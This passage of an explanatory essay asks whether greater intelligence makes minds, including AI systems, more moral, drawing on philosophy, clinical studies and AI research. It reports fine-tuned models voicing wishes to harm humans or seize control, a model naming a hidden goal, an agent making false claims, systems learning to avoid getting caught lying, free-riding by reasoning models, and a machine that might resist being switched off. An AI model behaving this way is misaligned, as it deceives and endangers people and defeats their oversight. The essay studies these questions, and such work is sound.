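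Aaronson calls the Second World War a huge test of the orthogonality thesis. He says most scientists and scholars who supported the Nazis were second-rate, and that the Allies attracted the better minds partly because their cause was more moral. But many of the scientists he lists on the Allied side were Jewish, so they had strong reason to oppose Hitler even without any special moral insight.

The history of moral reform is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A pamphlet about conditions on slave ships could turn readers against the slave trade because most of them already found such suffering horrible. Education improved their conduct by showing them what their existing motives required. A reader without those motives would have learned the same facts but not been moved by them.

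### Agents that can question their goals

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. When these people say that a superintelligence would escape human control, they mean *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater. When they say that it could have any goal, they mean *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals an agent has. Humans have general intelligence and can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

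Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, to show how odd the usual picture is. On that picture, the system can work out that it could win by bribing its opponent, that it cannot win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances, but it cannot work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. They ask why a system that can consider so much beyond the game would stop short of that conclusion.

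They consider several possible answers. Perhaps intelligent agents cannot reflect on their goals, or would never bother to, or would not change them, or would not act on the change. They reject all of these because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly. But the humans who do this also have social motives, so their example shows that reflection can change the goals of a mind like ours, but not whether it would do so without those motives.

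In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung replies that defenders of the orthogonality thesis can accept that the machine could have all of these thoughts. It might be able to reconsider its goals, and it might answer moral questions better than anyone else, but it would still need a motive to change its goals. In a short summary of the paper, Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. He has a reason to keep that goal, because without it he might join the other side and make his old team more likely to lose. Similarly, a machine that wants only paperclips will expect there to be fewer of them if it starts to want something else.

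Dung offers two explanations of why humans change their final goals when such a machine would not. One is that humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not entirely convincing, because hunger strikers starve themselves for a cause. The other is that humans and AI systems are very different, so intelligence and goals could be independent in machines even if they are linked in humans.

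A better explanation may be that the hunger striker weighs her hunger against something else she already cares about. Much human reflection on goals seems to work this way. A mind with only one goal would have nothing to weigh it against. Aaronson doubts that powerful AI systems will have a single goal, since neither ChatGPT nor most people do. He may be right, in which case reflection could change a machine's goals, but the outcome would depend on the goals it started with.

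Some philosophers think that reflection can also show a goal to be foolish in itself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, even though he knows he will mind the agony as much as anyone when it comes. He has no false beliefs, yet his preference seems irrational. If he were clever enough, he might see that the day of the week cannot matter, and a clever enough machine might likewise see that making paperclips cannot matter.

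Bostrom also discusses this man, using him to defend the orthogonality thesis by arguing that an agent could be a perfect planner and still lack some other part of full rationality. The man can plan his week as well as anyone. If his preference is a mistake, the kind of intelligence Bostrom has in mind does not correct it.

### Moral internalism

A mind might understand what is right and still not care about doing it. Many rationalists answer with *moral internalism*, the view that sincerely judging an act right brings some motivation to do it. Suppose a woman says she ought to visit her sick father but feels no inclination to go. An internalist thinks she does not mean it or does not fully understand what she is saying. A *moral externalist* thinks she may be sincere, and that the motivation has to come from something else, such as love or fear of what her family will say.

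The argument in *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* goes roughly as follows:

1. There are true facts about morality, a view that philosophers call *moral realism*.
2. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs.
3. So they tend to have more true moral beliefs.
4. Believing that an act is wrong is a very good reason, and a motive, not to do it.
5. So superintelligent agents are likely to be moral.

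Strong externalism would block step 4, a point conceded in a footnote to the argument. Internalism alone does not establish step 5 either, because it guarantees only *some* motivation. People who sincerely think they ought to exercise often feel slightly motivated to go to the gym but stay home.

Dung discusses a similar argument by the mathematician Olle Häggström and gives figures from a 2020 survey of philosophers. Among specialists in the foundations of ethics, about 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 41% towards internalism and 45% towards externalism. The argument depends on both realism and internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% of the specialists would accept or lean towards both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

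Many internalists also hold a weaker view, that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. If being "psychologically normal" includes having ordinary empathy and guilt, this view leaves open whether moral judgements would motivate a mind without them. The definition then assumes social motives, which makes them a hidden constant again.

Dung accepts the strong version for the sake of argument and thinks that it still does not help. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice and feel no wish to follow it. Philosophers call such a person an *amoralist*. Strong internalists can agree that he might exist, but they say that when he calls lying wrong, he is not really judging it to be wrong. He may just be reporting what other people call wrong. In the same way, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then kill everybody.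 Strong internalism implies that it was not making a sincere moral judgement, but that would not make it any less dangerous.

Steps 3 and 4 are therefore hard to combine, because "moral belief" can mean two things. If it means whatever allows someone to answer moral questions correctly, greater intelligence probably does bring more moral beliefs, but they need not motivate. If it means a belief that motivates by definition, step 4 holds, but nobody has shown that intelligence brings beliefs of that kind. The rationalist needs a further premise, that a mind cannot understand morality thoroughly without coming to care about it.

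### Titanium cubes

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares deny that premise in *Orthogonality*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which supplements their book about the dangers of superintelligence. They imagine a competent person who can feed their family only by selling titanium cubes. This person would get good at making cubes and keep making them even though cubes are boring. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that for any mind that can work out how to make cubes when it has a reason to, there could be another in which the same calculations control its actions directly, so that it makes cubes for their own sake.

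This mind could also calculate which acts are good, probably better than any human, but it would still choose whichever option produced the most cubes. Yudkowsky and Soares compare morality with humour. An alien might learn to predict exactly which jokes make people laugh without finding any of them funny, and no argument could make it find them funny.

A rationalist can object that the comparison with laughter assumes what it is supposed to prove. Someone who predicts laughter has learned something about people, but someone who understands why torture is wrong may have learned a fact about torture itself that gives everyone a reason to avoid it. On this view, a mind that only predicted human moral judgments would lack the most important part of ethics. Perhaps it would, but it would be no worse at producing cubes. The argument about cubes depends on the premise that a mind can have moral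 knowledge, or at least as much as it needs to predict people and make plans, without moral motivation.

Even if that premise is true, the argument shows only that such minds are possible, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. Aaronson accepts that possibility, so their disagreement with him is about how often a mind that learns to think well would acquire good goals along the way.

The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggests that the ability to respond to evidence and the ability to respond to ethical considerations may develop together by default, so that removing the second would seriously damage the first. If so, a mind that cared about cubes instead of its family might be a much worse planner.

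Dung thinks that current methods of training AI suggest the opposite. In reinforcement learning, a system learns whatever behaviour earns it a numerical reward, and its designers can choose almost any reward. Systems that play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever, which is effective but serves no useful purpose. Dung leaves open whether almost any reward could also teach a system to solve a wide range of real-world problems, since it might learn that ability from only some kinds of reward (see "Whether AI systems acquire human motives in training").

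### Why people act on their conclusions

Singer partly agrees with Hume. "Alone and unaided, reason cannot give rise to action," he writes, and he observes that some swindlers reason brilliantly. But he thinks reasoning can produce a motive, the wish to be consistent. He compares this to driving, which people took up for transport and then began to enjoy for its own sake. People who give impartial reasons to justify themselves may likewise come to prefer acting on those reasons. He cites the psychologist Leon Festinger, who thought inconsistency makes people uncomfortable in something like the way hunger does.

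The desire for consistency is the rationalist's most promising route, because a machine might have it without any social motive. But it does not guarantee moral behaviour. Singer points out that a selfish person could adopt self-interest as their supreme principle and use moral language only to impress others. Such a person would be a hypocrite but would not be inconsistent.

He thinks few people choose this life, because constantly deceiving one's friends is uncomfortable and most people have too much natural sympathy and too many emotional ties to their community. He adds that people who live only for their own pleasure tend to get bored. These claims are plausible for humans, and the most important ones depend on empathy and attachment. Singer's account of how reason widens concern therefore needs much the same motives the rationalist hoped to do without. In an afterword 30 years later,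 he says he has become more open to the idea that there is objective moral truth. That makes step 1 of the argument above more attractive to him, but a consistent hypocrite could still know the truth and ignore it.

### What psychopaths know

Psychopathic people seem to provide a test of whether moral understanding is enough to motivate. If they know right from wrong and do not care, it is not enough. If they do not really know, they are no evidence against the rationalist view, and might even support Railton's idea that moral and other abilities develop together.

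James Blair (1995), in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, compared ten psychopathic patients in British high-security hospitals with ten other patients. He used a test developed for children, which includes moral offences, such as hitting another child, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Young children usually say talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting would still be wrong. The psychopathic patients treated the two kinds of offence much more alike, and they said less about the harm to victims.

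Blair concluded that the psychopathic patients did not grasp the distinction between moral and conventional offences. But their error was unexpected: they treated breaches of convention as being as serious as moral offences, and as wrong even without a rule against them. Patients who hope for release have an obvious reason to disapprove of everything, which may explain their answers.

In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) gave 109 prisoners a mixed list of offences and told them how many were moral ones, so the prisoners could not label every offence moral. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some parts of the psychopathy scale did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong. However, a prisoner could sort the list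 correctly just by knowing what other people think is wrong.

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) stated a bold conclusion in their title, *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*. They gave psychopathic offenders, other offenders and healthy people a set of dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. All three groups showed the same pattern of judgements, including that causing the harm by physical contact was worse than causing it from a distance. But the groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Someone could also judge imaginary dilemmas as others do without understanding why cruelty is wrong.

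A strong internalist can accept all these results. Psychopathic people may use words like "wrong" correctly without making real moral judgements, just as the amoral professor does. No test of verdicts can rule this out if the only sign of a real judgement is that it motivates. The studies are more of a problem for anyone who thinks intelligence reliably turns correct verdicts into good conduct, since greater intelligence doesn't clearly improve the conduct of very callous people.

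### Patients with frontal-lobe damage

*Severe Disturbance of Higher Cognition After Bilateral Frontal Lobe Ablation* (Eslinger and Damasio, 1985) describes a patient known as EVR, a successful accountant with a family and a good reputation. When he was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumour along with parts of both frontal lobes. Afterwards he lost jobs, went bankrupt after going into business with a man of doubtful reputation, divorced, and soon remarried and divorced again. His IQ was still well above average, but he could spend hours deciding where to eat, comparing menus and seating plans.

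*Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge* (Saver and Damasio, 1991) later tested his social knowledge. He could suggest several ways of handling an awkward situation, predict their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas at least as well as most adults. But he seemed to have lost much of the emotional response that would normally help him choose. Patients with similar damage hardly sweated when they looked at pictures of disasters and injuries, which usually make people sweat slightly.

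EVR's case is good evidence that a person can keep their moral understanding while their conduct deteriorates. It is weaker evidence that moral understanding in particular fails to motivate, because he also failed to act on what he knew about money and restaurants, and he harmed himself as much as anyone. An internalist who thinks that moral judgements motivate practically rational people can say that EVR was no longer practically rational. He had also learned about right and wrong in the 35 years before his brain was damaged, so his case does not show that a mind that had never had the usual feelings could acquire such knowledge.

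*Impairment of Social and Moral Behavior Related to Early Damage in Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, 1999) describes two rarer cases that come closer to showing what happens in that situation. One was a woman who was run over at 15 months, and the other was a man who had a frontal tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable, middle-class families, and their siblings developed normally. As young adults they stole, lied, neglected their own children and showed little guilt.

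Their general intelligence was normal, but unlike EVR they also reasoned badly about moral problems, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment, as young children do. This suggests that normal intelligence and a good upbringing are not enough to teach a person morality if the brain areas that connect feelings to choices have not worked since early in life. It counts against step 3 of the internalist's argument, at least at normal levels of intelligence.

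But a rationalist can reply that these two patients never understood morality, so they cannot show that understanding fails to motivate. They might even be evidence for Railton, since their moral reasoning and their concern for others failed together. Both patients had trouble learning from punishment and considering future consequences, and either problem could lead someone who cared about other people to behave badly. The evidence also comes from only two people, whose injuries differed.

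Machines may not resemble either kind of patient. EVR acquired his moral knowledge while his feelings worked normally, and the younger patients never fully acquired it. A language model can learn what people say about right and wrong from its training text, without a childhood in which it is affected by punishment and other people's distress. It could therefore answer moral questions well without having any social motives, so good answers would be weak evidence of such motives.

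The better human evidence for the rationalist view may come from autistic people. In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency*, Jeanette Kennett (2002) points out that some autistic people find it very hard to work out what others feel but are strongly committed to fairness and duty. She argues that they behave morally because they take reasons seriously, much as Kant described. But autistic people mostly have difficulty with cognitive empathy, while their affective empathy is often intact. Many are deeply upset when they learn that they have hurt someone, so their conscientiousness may still rest on a social motive.

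## Whether AI systems acquire human motives in training

Most of the people whose writing a language model learns from cared about others, so the model might acquire some of that concern along with the right answers to moral questions. Step 5 of the argument, that some artificial minds may lack social motives, would then not apply to the systems people use today.

### What each stage of training could pass on

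Developers train a system such as ChatGPT or Claude in stages. In *pre-training*, they adjust a neural network until it is good at predicting what comes next in an enormous amount of text. Predicting text well takes more than a knowledge of grammar. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he sends a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly from Linda's request, a network has to represent what David wants and how he might feel about letting a friend down.

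In *post-training*, the network writes the assistant's side of conversations, and developers adjust the network to make the replies they prefer more likely. They may use fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, or reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies and completed tasks.

In training, a network could learn about guilt, as a con man does, and so predict that someone who has broken a neighbour's window will probably apologise. It could learn to imitate a guilty person and write the apology whenever a conversation calls for one. Or it could acquire something that works as a motive, a state that pushes it towards repairing harm even in unfamiliar situations, when nobody expects remorse and a different action would earn a higher score.

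Pre-training clearly provides knowledge of human motives and skill at imitating them, but whether it provides a working motive is disputed. Post-training might strengthen an imitated motive until it works like a real one, but it might also create drives that no human has. Networks that began with random settings have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, without seeing any human games. They pursue a goal very effectively, and nothing about that goal came from human feelings.

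A language model's kind words are no better evidence of a motive than its correct moral answers. Marks and his co-authors describe how a Claude model running a vending business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie, which it could not do. When a similar system says it is sorry about someone's bereavement, it may likewise be describing sorrow it doesn't have.

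### Imitation and what might replace it

Steven Byrnes accepts that current language models are not ruthless. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), which concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), he attributes this to imitation, because the models get nearly all their abilities from predicting what people would write, and most people are not ruthless. In *Foom & Doom 2* he calls imitation the trick that makes it easy to get helpful and honest behaviour from them.

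He doesn't expect the trick to keep working. He thinks an AI that could invent new sciences would have to search for actions that achieve its goals, using any means available. If its goal is for people to be happy, forcibly drugging them would meet it. If its training punishes lying, it may learn only to avoid getting caught.

Byrnes worries most about "brain-like" AI, which nobody has built yet and which would learn about the world and pursue rewards roughly as a brain does. Without built-in social drives, he expects it to see people as complicated objects to manipulate. Raising it in a loving family would not help. People have tried that with wolves and chimpanzees, sometimes with terrible injuries as a result. The children from Romanian institutions were born with human drives but lacked care, while a chimpanzee in a human household lacks those drives however well it is cared for.

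Byrnes's argument is weaker for systems that grow out of language models. One reader replied that such a system might learn to pursue goals and keep human-like ones, because it started by imitating people. After all, people pursue goals too, and their social instincts stop most of them from being ruthless. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment about millions of language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make scientific progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks the only way that would work is to test which ideas achieve results, and that over the centuries this would dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

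That is possible, but selection for results need not remove kindness if it does not make the results worse. Byrnes also relies on the claim that language models owe little of their ability to reinforcement learning, which he admits is not obvious. The more they owe to it, the better today's models are as a test of his prediction.

### Values that come with the data

Some people expect AI systems to keep human values because the text they are trained on contains those values. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a superintelligence could in principle have any goal, but claims that one descended from language models would carry "the deep structure of human values" without anyone imposing those values from outside. This is an argument rather than a finding. The idea, discussed earlier, that people learn most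 of their values gives it some support, since much of what they learn from is also in the training text.

But the training text also contains the values of torturers, swindlers and people who enjoy cruelty to animals. A network that learns to predict all of it learns about all the motives in it equally well, so something else must determine which ones affect its behavior.

The mix of texts used in pre-training is one influence on the motives an AI system acquires. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and others (2026), who added descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to the pre-training text and got a worse-behaved assistant. Adding descriptions of good behaviour produced a better-behaved one. A model can also pick up people's fears about machines from these texts. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model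 wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Its post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that answer, but paperclips are a stock example in stories about dangerous AI.

### The assistant as a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, writing on the blog of Anthropic, which makes Claude, think the system people talk to is best understood as a character. During pre-training, the network becomes like an author who can write many kinds of people. Post-training then settles what one character, the Assistant, is like. On this view, it makes sense to ask what the Assistant wants, just as one can ask what David wants, even if the network itself wants nothing.

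If they are right, an assistant's motives will be recognisably human, including its vices, which would be things like resentment or ambition. But the motives would last only as long as the character does. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and others (2025), who found a direction in the network's internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like its current character is. Emotional conversations could move the character away from the Assistant's usual position, and its behaviour changed accordingly. Without the format of a conversation, the character may not appear at all. When the researchers typed a request for a poem about cats as plain text, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a computer file and wrote more of the file.

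An AI system may also act on something besides the character it plays. Suppose developers reward a system for keeping users talking. It might learn to switch from a cheerful character to a gloomy or flirtatious one whenever a user seems bored. None of the characters would have to care about keeping the user, but the system as a whole would behave as if it did. A compassionate character would then be poor protection, because the system would drop it when compassion stopped keeping the user talking.

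Marks and colleagues do not know how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. Their intuitive impression is that the character did not become a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training. But they expect much more post-training would give networks more opportunity to develop goals that belong to no character.

### When a narrow lesson turns a model hostile

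Evidence about characters comes from an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes in response to simple programming requests. The models then expressed wishes to harm humans or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Crable's USC Dornsife article *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* quotes the psychologist Roshni Lulla on a similar case, in which false answers to trivia questions, such as that Paris is the capital of Germany, led a model to make racist remarks and talk about killing humans.

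The character view explains this as a change in the network's estimate of who the Assistant is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network starts with a 99% probability that the Assistant is an honest programmer and a 1% probability that he is malicious. Suppose also that an honest programmer leaves a serious hole in 1 program out of 100, and a malicious one in 50 out of 100.

1. The odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 99.
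2. Each program with a hole is 50 times likelier from a malicious programmer, so it multiplies the odds by 50.
3. After one such program, the odds are 50 to 99, or about a 34% chance of malice.
4. After two, they are 2,500 to 99, or about 96%.

A malicious person also has other unpleasant habits, so they come along with the bad code.

If a user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a lesson on security, honest and malicious programmers are about equally likely to supply it, so under this explanation supplying it should not shift the odds between them. Researchers who reworded the requests in this way found that the model learned to write the insecure code without becoming broadly hostile. Marks and colleagues compare this training to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. They consider the strict version of the idea, that training works exactly like weighing evidence, somewhat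 too strong.

Studies of the network's internal activity also fit this explanation. Researchers can identify *features*, patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, and strengthen or weaken them to see how the model's behavior changes. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that controlled much of the hostility. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training text. So fine-tuning seems to have activated a villainous character that the model had already learned in pre-training.

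Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the hostility is broad but worse on some questions than others. They varied the learning schedule to look for a model that had learned the narrow lesson equally well without the broader damage, but did not find a convincing one. The network's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how bad its answer would be afterwards. This would be expected if the villain was already present, though some questions may invite worse answers from any model.

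These experiments do not show whether the model acquired a motive or is playing a part, since either could change its conduct in many unrelated situations at once. They do bear on the argument about intelligence. The fine-tuning taught the model very little and presumably left its general ability and its knowledge of right and wrong much as they were, yet its apparent attitude to people reversed. Nobody can do the same in humans, changing social motives while holding intelligence constant.

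The experiments also suggest that traits can go together in a model because they go together in people. Marks and colleagues mention a network that researchers trained to use old-fashioned names for birds, which then stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the 19th century. If clever people in books and articles are usually kind, a network trained on that writing might make a clever character kind too. The link would come from human writing rather than from intelligence itself, so training on text full of brilliant villains could reverse it.

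### Consistent preferences

A motive should also produce stable choices. *Utility Engineering* (2025) gave language models many pairs of possible events and asked which they preferred. Larger models gave firmer answers and were more consistent when the wording changed. They also produced fewer *cycles*, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle for a quarter of all sets of three events on average, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles.

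The researchers then checked whether a *utility function*, a single scale of how much each outcome is worth, could reproduce the choices. According to *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), work of this kind uses a Thurstonian model. It gives each outcome an average value μ and a spread σ, since preferences wobble, and predicts the chance of choosing A over B as

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

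where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose that A, B and C have average values of 2, 1 and 0, all with a spread of 1. The formula predicts that the model will choose A over B 76% of the time, B over C 76% of the time, and A over C 92% of the time. If it actually chose A over C only half the time, no such scale would fit. The scales fitted better as the models got larger.

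The consistency of a language model's answers is good evidence against the common assumption that they are a jumble of biases from its training text. It is weak evidence of a motive, because a network that is good at playing one well-defined character should also answer consistently, and larger networks are probably better at staying in character. Answering a question about an imaginary event also has no consequences for the model. Consistency is not evidence of kindness either, since a machine that wanted only paperclips would have perfectly consistent preferences.

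Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write as the user instead of the Assistant. They gave it an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between two tasks for the model. Heads meant a task the model usually prefers, such as a probability puzzle, and tails meant one it usually avoids, such as working out how to poison a city's water. When the model completed the user's sentence saying how the coin had landed, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. They repeated this with every pairing of five preferred and five avoided tasks, swapping which side of the coin each task was on, for 50 versions in total. The model usually favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task. The same network before post-training gave each side about 50%.

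If the model were like an actor who played the Assistant only when speaking the Assistant's lines, it would have no reason to rig the coin. So the preference extends beyond the Assistant's lines, and post-training put it there. But it may not be a preference about people's welfare. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changes the subject when given the start of a recipe for anthrax, whoever seems to be writing. Post-training may have taught it to avoid harmful text of any kind, as a person might learn to avoid a swear word. A version of the experiment with two harmless tasks, one of which the model prefers, would help to distinguish these explanations.

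### Emotions inside the network

Language models also express feelings that nobody seems to have trained them to express. Claude models express distress after repeated requests for harmful material. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes writes as if panicking when it plays the video game Pokémon, and its reasoning tends to get worse at those times. The worse reasoning might suggest that the panic is more than words, but a network that imitates panic thoroughly would also imitate the mistakes that panicking people make in stories.

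Finding features for human traits inside a network does not settle whether it has acquired human motives. Researchers have found features for traits such as secrecy and sycophancy that are active when people in the training text show those traits, and strengthening one makes the Assistant behave that way. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a network may represent fear because a user or a character in a story is afraid. Strengthening the feature will then change what the network writes, because it uses its concept of fear to predict text, whether or not anything in the system is afraid.

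*Functional Emotion Without Character* asks for evidence that the internal state follows the system's own history and circumstances, beyond what human ideas about emotion would lead a network to write. To test for guilt, researchers might have a system delete someone's files by mistake during a long task, in a record with no emotional language. They could then check whether a guilt-like state appears, persists through unrelated work and makes the system more likely to restore the files when it gets no reward for doing so. A sceptic could still say that the system was predicting what a guilty assistant would do. If the state reliably led to repair in every situation, that objection would matter more for deciding what the system feels than for the people whose files it had deleted.

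### Building the motive in

If training on text doesn't give an AI a lasting motive, engineers could try to build one in. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, Byrnes distinguishes two approaches. For a "controlled" AI, engineers choose the goal, such as designing a better solar cell without harmful side effects. For a "social-instinct" AI, they give it drives like the inborn human ones, perhaps without spite, and accept whatever goals grow out of them, much as people trust the next generation. He thinks both approaches deserve work, but there is no natural example of the controlled kind, whereas human instincts sometimes produce decent people. Like Bostrom, he would not count on intelligence to supply the missing motive, whatever its link with good conduct in humans.

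The hard part is specifying the drive. Byrnes thinks that rewarding a machine for other people's pleasure, as sympathy rewards humans in his account, would on its own produce a machine that straps everyone to a table and gives them heroin. A reward for approval would push it to alter people's brains until they adored it. He hopes that if the two rewards are combined, pride in being honest and respectful would restrain the sympathy, as long as the sympathy is neither too weak to matter nor strong enough to override everything else.

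A small calculation with invented figures shows why that balance might not last. The machine multiplies other people's pleasure by a weight, *w*.

1. Ordinary help gives someone 1 unit of pleasure and costs the machine 1 unit of its other goals. It is worth *w* − 1 to the machine, which therefore helps only if *w* is above 1.
2. Drugging someone gives 50 units, but the programmers have built in an aversion worth 100. Drugging beats helping if 50*w* − 100 is more than *w* − 1, which means a *w* above about 2.
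3. Any weight between 1 and 2 makes the machine helpful and safe.
4. A cleverer machine finds a drug that gives 5,000 units. Now drugging wins whenever *w* is above about 0.02, so no weight makes it both helpful and safe.

In this example, the machine has a social motive, but the motive is slightly wrong, so more intelligence makes its conduct worse. The result depends on the aversion staying fixed at 100. Byrnes hopes that pride would work differently, as part of how the machine sees itself, and that it would produce a stronger aversion as the plans became more extreme.

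The programmers also have to specify whose feelings count. Human instincts respond to faces and voices and then spread unevenly, so that some people care about flies and others ignore foreigners. A machine whose concern was too narrow might feel about humans as most humans feel about bacteria, while one whose concern was too broad might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Engineers can write a program to detect faces, but they would also need to find the machine's learned concept of a person's suffering and attach the reward to it. The same problem arises for genes in the case of Rita's insulting remark.

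Antonio Damasio, the neuroscientist who studied EVR, the accountant with frontal-lobe damage, would build an empathic AI starting from self-preservation. In Crable's account of his view, a human sociopath at least fears pain and death, while an AI fears nothing, so teaching it to say sympathetic things only produces a better-mannered sociopath. In a 2019 paper, Damasio and a colleague proposed giving machines internal variables that represent their own health and having them try to keep those variables in balance. Harmful actions would upset the balance, and good ones would restore it. Damasio says that an empathic AI must act as if harm to others were harm to itself.

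Somebody would still have to decide which actions upset the balance, so the proposal moves the specification problem without solving it. A machine that helps only to restore its own balance is like the women in Batson's experiment who felt little in common with Elaine, most of whom left when they could. The machine could get the same relief by not noticing the harm. A machine that guards its own health may also resist people who try to switch it off.

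Nobody has yet shown that the proposal works in a system as capable as a language model. Lulla finds that a little prompting is enough to make chatbots take on psychopathic, manipulative and narcissistic personalities, and that they often go further than the prompt asks. Prompts for extreme kindness have much less effect and leave them "kind of neutral". Kindness may be harder to elicit than malice, or post-training may already have made the chatbots about as kind as they can easily get. Crable gives no figures, so it is hard to tell. Either way, if a few sentences can make an assistant callous, its motives depend heavily on the role it is playing.

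Built-in drives might be sturdier, but Byrnes worries about what would happen to them in a machine far more powerful than the people around it. When he is tempted to be dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence could be certain that nobody would catch it. He tentatively concludes that pride in being honest can survive this, since he minds lying even to people who would not care, but only if the designers set up the drives in the right way. He says his rough idea of how to do that falls far short of a plan.

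## How cooperation changes as AI systems become more capable

Developers can make one AI system far more capable than another and see whether the more capable one treats others better, which nobody can do with people. Language models don't inherit the drives of a human infant, so any social motive they have is learned or imitated. Comparing weak and strong models might therefore show what intelligence does when *S*, the strength of social motives, is well below the human range, although nobody knows how far below.

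Such a comparison should measure three things separately:

- **Moral knowledge:** whether a model can tell which acts people consider wrong.
- **Moral advice:** what it recommends when someone asks.
- **Conduct:** what it does when its own choice affects others.

Moral knowledge will almost certainly improve with capability, so it is weak evidence of good conduct on its own. The models being compared should also have had similar training, because a developer who makes a model more capable has usually changed how it treats people too.

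### A public goods game

Economists study behavior with games in which helping others means giving something up. Li and Shirado (2025) used a four-player public goods game in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them all in a shared pot. The experimenters double the pot and split it evenly among all four players, including any who put nothing in.

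| Other players who contribute | Your points if you contribute | Your points if you keep yours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping the points always earns a player 50 more than contributing. But players get 200 each if everyone contributes and only 100 each if nobody does. A player who keeps the points and takes a share of what others contribute is a *free-rider*.

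Li and Shirado ran the game 100 times with each of eight models. Half of the models used extended reasoning, meaning they wrote out intermediate steps before answering.

| Developer | Contributions without extended reasoning | Contributions with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 96 (GPT-4o) | 20 (o1) |
| Google | 100 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 2 (Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) |
| DeepSeek | 23 (V3) | 0 (R1) |
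| Anthropic | 99 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 93 (the same model) |

The reasoning models contributed less in every case, though the difference for Claude was small. Over ten rounds, a group of four GPT-4o copies earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for a group of four o1 copies. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding.

The points were worth nothing to anyone, so a model that kept them did no harm. It may have treated the question as a textbook exercise, where the standard answer for a self-interested player is to keep the points. More capable models are probably better at recognising such exercises.

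### More reasoning in the same model

OpenAI trained o1 to solve difficult problems, so it differs from GPT-4o in more than how long it reasons. Li and Shirado avoided this confound by making GPT-4o itself reason in steps. GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered directly and 33% of the time after 15 steps. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also more than halved its contributions.

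These results are among the best-controlled available because the model's training was the same throughout. But GPT-4o chose its own reasoning steps, and in one trial the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest". The request to reflect may also have implied that the first answer was wrong.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a longer game with seven copies of a model. In each of 15 rounds, each copy got 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Each copy also chose between two groups, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other. The instructions did not suggest any goal.

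The four models without extended reasoning never free-rode, which would have meant contributing five tokens or fewer. Meta's Llama 3.3 contributed the most, averaging 18.7 tokens, slightly more than the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and free-rode in 69% of its decisions.

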